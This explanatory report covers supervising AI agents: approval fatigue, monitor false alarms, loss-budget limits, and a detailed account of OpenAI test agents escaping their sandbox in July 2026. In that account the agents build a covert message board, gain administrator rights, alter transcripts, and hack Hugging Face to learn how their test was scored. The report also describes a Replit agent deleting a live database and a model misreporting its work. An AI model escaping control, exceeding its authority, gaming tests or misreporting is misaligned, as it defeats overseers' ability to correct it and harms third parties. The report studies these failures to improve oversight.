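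These shares depend on the assumed accuracy of the clinicians. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 13% of Sonnet 5's cases would on average raise its accuracy to 76%. The reported share is probably higher partly because the policy also had to pass a statistical test on cases set aside for it. At the target accuracy, almost one verdict in four would still be wrong, which is far too many for most clinical uses.

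### Approval fatigue

People who answer the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

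A careful reviewer will approve 97% of commands if 97% are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

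The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, which could make them less careful. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could make them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that laws and company guidelines rely on a human in the loop, but supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Repeated prompts cause fatigue, and agents produce more text than anyone can read. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). As agents do more of the work, their supervisors get less practice and become worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this last effect as an irony of automation,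 because the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. The paper adds that developers may then train new agents on supervisors' careless approvals.

The evidence for these premises varies. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. The experiment also suggests that fatigue is not the main problem, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The aquarium task and the developers' shortcuts are consistent with the claim that reviewers have too much to read. Automation bias would help explain why Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had looked reasonable.

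The claim about lost skills has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation and an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. That study did not test people who supervise agents. They raise the effect on training as a possibility but have not measured it.

People do still read some of what they approve. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, against 3% of individual commands, though many of those rejections are probably about taste and not safety. Experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Asking fewer and larger questions may therefore keep reviewers more attentive, but none of these studies tested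 whether it helps them catch dangerous actions.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important decisions and help them catch up on what the agent has done. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and let them keep practising the underlying work. Each measure takes up staff time. If rotation and practice cut the capacity in the first example from 100 requests an hour to 85, the average wait when 80 requests arrive each hour rises from 3 minutes to 12.

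### Automated monitors

An automated monitor checks each action and passes only suspicious ones to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, over six times the share that testers blocked. It did not get worse as sessions went on, and it can check far more actions than people can. But harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

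Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises nine or ten true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At three minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 50 hours a day, compared with 50,000 hours to review every action. Two reviewers on duty at all times could not keep up with 42 alarms an hour, while three would be busy 70% of the time.

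A lower false-alarm rate would help the reviewers far more than higher sensitivity. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, the review would take about five and a half hours. Catching every harmful action would add only one true alarm every two days. Reviewers must also recognise the true alarms among the false ones. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop only one or two of the nine or ten. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security monitoring centres.

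Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, like its classifiers for policy violations, saves computation by running a longer reasoning step only on what a quick check has flagged. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates come from only 52, so the full monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

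At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million actions would produce 4,000 false alarms and 200 hours of review. Claude Code avoids most of this work by returning a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. It goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually results in one retry. An operator can't rely on retries alone where blocking an action causes harm, such as a missed payment deadline.

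The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both miss the same ones. An agent and a monitor built on similar language models may share many errors. If both mistake a live database for a test copy, the monitor will let the agent delete it. A check that looks up which database it is would not depend on either model's judgment. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, but this does not prevent both models from making the same mistake.

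People's errors also overlap with a monitor's. Anthropic's monitor let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of these, though they would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the monitor's. Using the testers as well as the monitor would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to just under 90%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

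### Which alarms to read first

When staff can't read every alarm promptly, they can start with those where a mistake would cost the most. One way to rank them is to multiply the probability that an alarm is real by the cost of the harm it warns of. An alarm with a 2% chance of being a deletion that costs $500,000 has an expected cost of $10,000. One with a 60% chance of being a misdirected message that costs $50 to fix has an expected cost of $30 and can wait. Alarms should rank higher if the harm grows over time or can't be undone.

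This ordering can shorten the wait for the most important requests without extra staff. In the queue with 95 requests an hour and a capacity of 100, the average wait is 12 minutes. If ten of the requests each hour are urgent and the reviewer always takes them next, they wait about 1.2 minutes on average, while the others wait a little over 13.

The ranking works only if the monitor or its designers can judge the consequences in advance. A request to a public statistics portal looks harmless, so an intrusion like the one at Services Australia could end up near the bottom of the ranking. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed guard against a related error by sending outputs with low confidence scores to experts and also reviewing a random sample of those with high scores.

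Finding rare errors with such a sample takes a long time. Suppose reviewers read 18 of the 900 lowest-ranked alarms each day, which takes 54 minutes. After a month they have read 540. If none was serious, the rate of serious alarms could still be as high as about 0.56% by the rule of three, or as many as five a day among those nobody reads.

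## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could not see what the agents were trying to do, recognised the break-in late, and had already made one repair that did not last.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but let them fetch software from an internal package service called Artifactory. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

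The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Of the tasks they later discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

This account relies mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and added their own notes, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw some of the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

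On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before.

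Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it failed. While investigating the failure on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

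On 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the service came online, agents reached the internet by another route. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Rebuilding the service had erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and its agents still tended to look for such channels.

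The first break-in at Hugging Face came early on 11 July. Over the next two days, agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and the attack became apparent when several of them fitted together. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after the first break-in. Those two days included a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

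Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters slowed the work by blocking its requests, because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

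Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service. After this exchange, both companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

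| Signal | Time to the first break-in (11 July) | Time to containment (20 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see the message board, about 26 May | 46 days | 55 days |
| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | 14 days | 23 days |
| Discovery of the compromised service, 5 July | 6 days | 15 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 5 days too late | 4 days |
| Alert about unusual account use, 19 July | 8 days too late | 1 day |

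OpenAI contained the agents a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems. Containment could still protect OpenAI's network, which the agents had gone on to attack, but responders did not begin to shut down the runs until 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

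On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. They later discovered that one more version was still running and shut it down on 29 July, so the full stop took ten days.

### Missing data, misread data and unused authority

Some of the relevant data did not exist or was out of reach. OpenAI used monitors to read models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI could not see Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could not see OpenAI's network.

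The late May sighting of the board involved a different kind of failure, because the company had the information but the leaders of the July response did not. They treated the compromise as a security flaw in one service and fixed that flaw. If they had known that agents had been sharing ways out of their sandboxes for weeks, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluations off until they also understood the agents' behaviour.

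On 27 June the on-call staff had the central facts but underestimated their seriousness. A harmless explanation was readily available, because a test that asks models to hack produces signals that look like hacking even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts had been false alarms, so it is hard to say how poor the judgement was at the time.

It is harder to tell whether anyone had the authority to stop the run and declined to use it, because OpenAI does not explain who could have overruled the on-call advice. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the old ones were presumably unclear. On 5 July, responders did use their authority and shut the service down within a day of its failure. OpenAI then made the weak decision to approve the restart.

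*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an excerpt from a New York Times report that describes a clearer case. According to the excerpt, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no extra security followed comes from unnamed employees. If the account is right, people who could have ordered better monitoring knew of the problem and put the schedule first.

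### METR's six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest independent account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

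The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators too ran into the safety filters, until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access.

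These tools were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the tool's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The tools wrote over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check against the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the tools had lied to them but could not rule it out.

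The records were also incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a broader set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first, and the investigators substantially revised their account. To test how complete the records were, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although the changes the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

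The transcripts did change the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many could already work out the answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting their answers, without attacking Hugging Face. An operator who saw only the commands would have had little chance of guessing the agents' motive.

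The investigation provides little information about OpenAI's missed signals. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal inquiry. The account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the METR report, though Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They add that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing.

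### An avoidable omission or a harder limit?

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If these findings are right, OpenAI already had many of the safeguards it needed but had not applied them to its own tests.

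OpenAI reported these results, and no outsider has confirmed them. The company calls some preliminary. After studying the incident, it also improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave some attackers among tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests would not have helped in the form customers get. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But they would also have flagged honest attempts at the test, since hacking was the task. A useful monitor would have to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. The chain-of-thought monitors could in principle do that, because some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task.

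OpenAI staff saw the message board in May, identified it again on 27 June and found a compromised service on 5 July, all before the break-in. This is the strongest evidence of an omission, and it does not depend on how well any monitor would have worked. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter post that they "should have".

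Other facts point to a limit that better management would not have removed. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, so OpenAI could not have fixed them in advance. The agents also appear to have gone from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. A team that reviews its logs once a day could have missed the whole expansion. There were so many records that even investigators with unusual access and a large computing budget had to rely on tools they did not trust.

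The late attribution is weaker evidence of a practical limit than it looks. The two companies could have identified the source more easily together than either could from its own records, and they were in contact from 17 July. Hugging Face had publicly described a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes that seemed to run on security-research software. That description fitted OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI might have found the link three days sooner by searching its network records for traffic to Hugging Face. The attack was over by then, so the benefit would have been stopping the agents inside OpenAI's own network earlier.

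The volume of data made the incident hard to understand, but not hard to notice. One alert and a short investigation were enough to find the message board on 27 June, without the need to read a thousand transcripts first. OpenAI could not have known that day how far the agents would go or that they would pick Hugging Face, but it could have stopped the run anyway.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. On 27 June, the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI's grading had placed the alert among the most severe. The staff on call at the time did not consider it serious enough to stop a test.

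## How much autonomy to grant, and how fast

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Before anything goes wrong, an operator decides how many agents to run and what they may do. An estimate of how long it would take to notice and correct a fault can guide that decision.

### The largest rate a loss budget allows

While a steady fault lasts, the harm grows in proportion to the response time. In symbols,

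L = r · p · c · T

where L is the loss, r is the number of actions a day, p is the share of them that go wrong, c is the cost of each wrong action and T is the response time in days. An operator who can afford to lose at most B to a single fault can rearrange this to find the highest acceptable rate:

r ≤ B / (p · c · T).

Suppose the operator of a billing agent can afford to lose $20,000. The operator expects a fault to spoil 2% of invoices, needs two days to respond, and spends $50 correcting each spoiled invoice. The agent may then send at most 10,000 invoices a day. If better monitoring cuts the response time to one day, the limit rises to 20,000.

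The share p is hard to estimate because the operator sets the limit before knowing what the fault will be. If a fault could spoil every invoice and take two days to correct, the limit would be 200 invoices a day. But customers would probably complain about such a fault quickly, and with a response time of one hour the limit would be 9,600 a day. The operator can calculate the limit for several plausible faults and use the lowest. For a growing fault the limit must be even lower, because the loss rises faster than the response time does.

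The formula also treats the response time as fixed, although a busier agent produces evidence of a fault sooner. If detection takes N runs and the remaining steps take D days, the agent completes N + rD runs before the correction takes effect. An operator who can tolerate M faulty-period runs therefore needs

r ≤ (M − N) / D.

When M is smaller than N, the agent uses up the budget before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm, however slowly the agent works. The operator then needs a better monitor, or failures that each use less of the budget, before it can deploy the agent.

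### Faults that happen once

The rule fails when an act causes the whole loss at once. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, causing a $2 million loss, stopping the agent a second later does not reduce the loss.

Having the agent act less often only makes the deletion less likely within a given period. If one action in a million is such a deletion and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one within a year is about 31%. At 500 actions a day, it is 17%. Testing helps little, because by the rule of three it would take three million clean runs to show that the true rate of such deletions is below one in a million, which is more than eight years of runs at 1,000 a day.

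The operator has to prevent irreversible deletions or require approval for them. It can withhold the permission to delete, or keep a second copy so that a deletion can be repaired. How much approval helps depends on how often the reviewer refuses dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce the chance of a deletion within the year from 31% to 27%.

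### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, an operator gives a new version a small share of the traffic and raises the share if no fault appears. In the earlier example, a failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and detecting the change takes about 36,000 runs. Suppose the decision and the rollback take another day. The full service handles a million runs a day.

| Share of traffic | Time to detect the fault | Runs before the rollback is complete |
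|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 52 minutes | 1,036,000 |
| 10% | 8.6 hours | 136,000 |
| 1% | 3.6 days | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 36 days | 37,000 |

At full traffic, almost all the exposure comes from the day the operator spends deciding and rolling back. Starting at 1% reduces the extra failures from about 1,036 to 46. Starting at 0.1% avoids only nine more failures and makes detection ten times slower, because the monitor still needs 36,000 runs. During that time, hardly anyone benefits if the update is good. Shortening the decision and rollback to one hour would achieve much of the same reduction, since a release to everyone would then expose about 78,000 runs.

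The operator should also wait somewhat longer than 3.6 days before moving to the next stage, because 3.6 days is an average delay and an alarm may come later.

All this assumes that the first users resemble the rest. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business, a trial that *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses to introduce the legal problems agents pose. The first version lost money in Anthropic's own offices, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts. Months later, a version with a better model, better tools and a second agent as its chief executive did much better there. That success did not carry over to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

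Faults that depend on scale can also go unnoticed in a small release, and an operator who tests with ten agents will learn little about how a thousand behave together. Waymo's confirmation checks worked while the service was small, and the message board that OpenAI's agents built was useful to them because many agents were running at once.

OpenAI staged the release of its Astra model by limiting who could use its advanced cyber functions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give most users a version that refuses such work, and to give the advanced functions to a small group at first. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced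 cyber capabilities*, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 59% of the time, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A lower rate slows the harm, but limits on an agent's authority can cap it, however late anyone notices.

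The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold a permission. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no changes. It could do so because his instruction did not remove its access to the database. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a new version could not reach the live data.

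Every exception to a ban gives an agent a possible way around it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced its models' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It later had other agents look for weaknesses, and they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no internet access.

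Spending limits work even when nobody has detected a fault. When OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, they used payment tokens that could specify a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time. A shopping agent with a $60 token can't spend $600, even if a fault goes unnoticed for a month. The operator also needs a limit on the total, or the agent could make a hundred payments of $60. And the limit has to cover every way the agent can lose money, because a cap on purchases would not have stopped the vending agent from giving away goods it already had.

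Limiting how fast agents can act gives people time to react. OpenAI's agents requested one address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. With a limit of 100 requests an hour, even 20,000 requests would have taken more than eight days. The limit has to apply to all of an operator's agents combined, because a thousand agents that each stay below it could still overwhelm a small website.

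Requiring approval only for consequential actions lets people focus on the decisions that matter most. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, asks the user before it buys something, but not before every click. OpenAI trained the model to recognise consequential actions, so if the model misjudges one, it may act without asking. A fixed rule in the payment software avoids this problem but covers only the actions its designers listed.

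Operators can also set an agent's permissions to expire. If permissions lapse after eight hours unless a person checks the agent's record and renews them, the operator can use eight hours in the loss-budget formula as the longest time a fault can run unexamined. Automatic renewal would remove this benefit. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)). An eight-hour limit would have cut all of those sessions short, although the models might have done some of the damage by then.

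An expiry date on an agent's access must also cover any access the agent creates or acquires. One of Anthropic's models found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained further credentials there. In July, OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts, which could have stayed active after the runs that created them ended. OpenAI has since reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays open even when no one needs it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

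### The value of waiting

An operator can sometimes learn more about a system before deploying it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer who builds on a natural area can't restore it later, but waiting keeps both options open while people learn what the area is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this flexibility has value even to someone who cares only about the average outcome. A calculation that compares building now with never building leaves that value out.

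Suppose an AI system gains 10 in each of two periods if it is sound, and causes a single irreversible loss of 30 if it is not. Let q be the chance of a fault. Deploying at once yields on average

20(1 − q) − 30q = 20 − 50q.

If waiting one period reveals whether the system is sound, the operator can wait and deploy it only if it is sound, which yields 10(1 − q) on average.

| Chance of a fault | Deploy at once | Wait one period |
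|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 9 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 5 | 7 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |

Deploying immediately has a positive expected value if the chance of a fault is below 40%, but waiting is better from 25% upwards. An operator who checks only that the expected value of deploying is positive will therefore deploy too early when the chance of a fault is between 25% and 40%.

One objection to waiting is that some facts come to light only through deployment. Anthropic could not have learned how journalists would treat the vending agent by running it in its own offices for more months. If waiting reveals nothing, it only loses a period of gains, and deploying at once is better whenever the chance of a fault is below 40%.

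A small trial can avoid this problem. Suppose the operator deploys the system to a tenth of its users in the first period, which reveals whether it is sound. A sound system gains 1 in that period and 10 in the next, while a faulty one loses only 3 before the operator withdraws it. The average gain is 11 − 14q, which is better than full deployment once q exceeds 25% and stays positive up to about 79%. So when only use can reveal a fault, a system that is probably faulty can still be worth trying, provided the trial is small and the harm shrinks with it.

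That condition fails for one-time faults. If a trial with a tenth of the users can still cause the whole loss of 30, for example by publishing a secret, the operator gives up most of the first period's gain without reducing that loss. The operator then has to learn another way, such as through a simulation with no access to real systems.

Waiting revealed faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model had not been good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. If the model misreported its work, users would have found it harder to notice when it exceeded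 its authorisation. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think operators should rule out the highest level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. The highest level consists of agents that can write and run their own code without fixed constraints.

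One argument for limiting autonomy is that risks to people rise as they give up more control. In 1980, for example, American warning computers falsely reported some 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other systems. A machine with authority to respond on its own might have started a war.

Even if the example holds, autonomy may not be the best measure of risk. An agent that reads public web pages unsupervised for a week puts less at risk than one that asks before every command but works on a live database. In the loss-budget formula, autonomy mainly raises the rate of actions and the response time, while the loss from each wrong action depends on what the agent can access.

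The second premise is that systems that leave some control with people offer most of the benefits of full autonomy at a lower risk. A later paper by two of the same researchers makes this premise harder to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that supervisors get tired, that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most companies can afford. They do not conclude that supervision is hopeless. But until operators support their supervisors better, a system with a human in the loop may be closer to full autonomy than its design suggests.

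The definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply. Whether a system belongs in the forbidden category can depend on whether its constraints hold, and an operator may discover a weakness only after they fail. The agents in OpenAI's tests were not fully autonomous on paper because they ran inside constraints, but they found a way out.

### Does slow adoption leave time to correct?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about the pace of change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and the adoption of those applications. They argue that adoption goes only as fast as people and organisations can change their habits, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an estimate, based on 2024 data, that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours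 in the United States.

If AI spreads over decades, people have time to find its faults while few depend on it, and to adapt their laws and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from failures, over drastic restrictions on development.

The incidents of 2026 show a gap in this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a developer's internal test, and so did the one that entered the Medicare portal. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have delayed either intrusion, because neither depended on customers adopting a product. Updates to products already in use can also spread quickly. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users within two days.

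A defender of their view can answer that these were ordinary security and testing failures with ordinary remedies, and that no catastrophe followed. OpenAI found that it already had many of the safeguards it needed, which supports this answer. But slow adoption leaves time to correct only faults that people notice and can reverse, and nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion for weeks.

### The cost of holding back

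Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that calls for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

As a rough calculation, suppose self-driving cars could replace human drivers for a trillion miles a year and cause 10% fewer deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 10,900 deaths a year, so each year of delay would lead to about 1,090 more deaths than deploying the cars. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, deploying them would cause about 1,090 extra deaths a year. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled many such futures in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of them, introducing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more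 lives than waiting until they were almost perfect.

This argument is strong when a fault shows up in statistics and an update can correct it across the fleet. It is weaker for an agent that could cause a very large loss in a single action, because the benefits of deploying a month earlier may never make up for that loss.

Refusing automation can also slow supervision. Hugging Face used agents to reconstruct the July attack in hours instead of days. When OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines, and a corrected version of Brotli has since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that kept its agents switched off might not have found the flaw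 before someone else did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI said this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

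On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it said it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. That training had resumed under tighter controls, but much of the work on Astra remained suspended (The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*). OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company also extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity, which increased the computing power required for the monitored work by about 20%.

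Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the end of August. It had stopped some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, although it had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic said the pause affected its riskier training environments and lasted several weeks.

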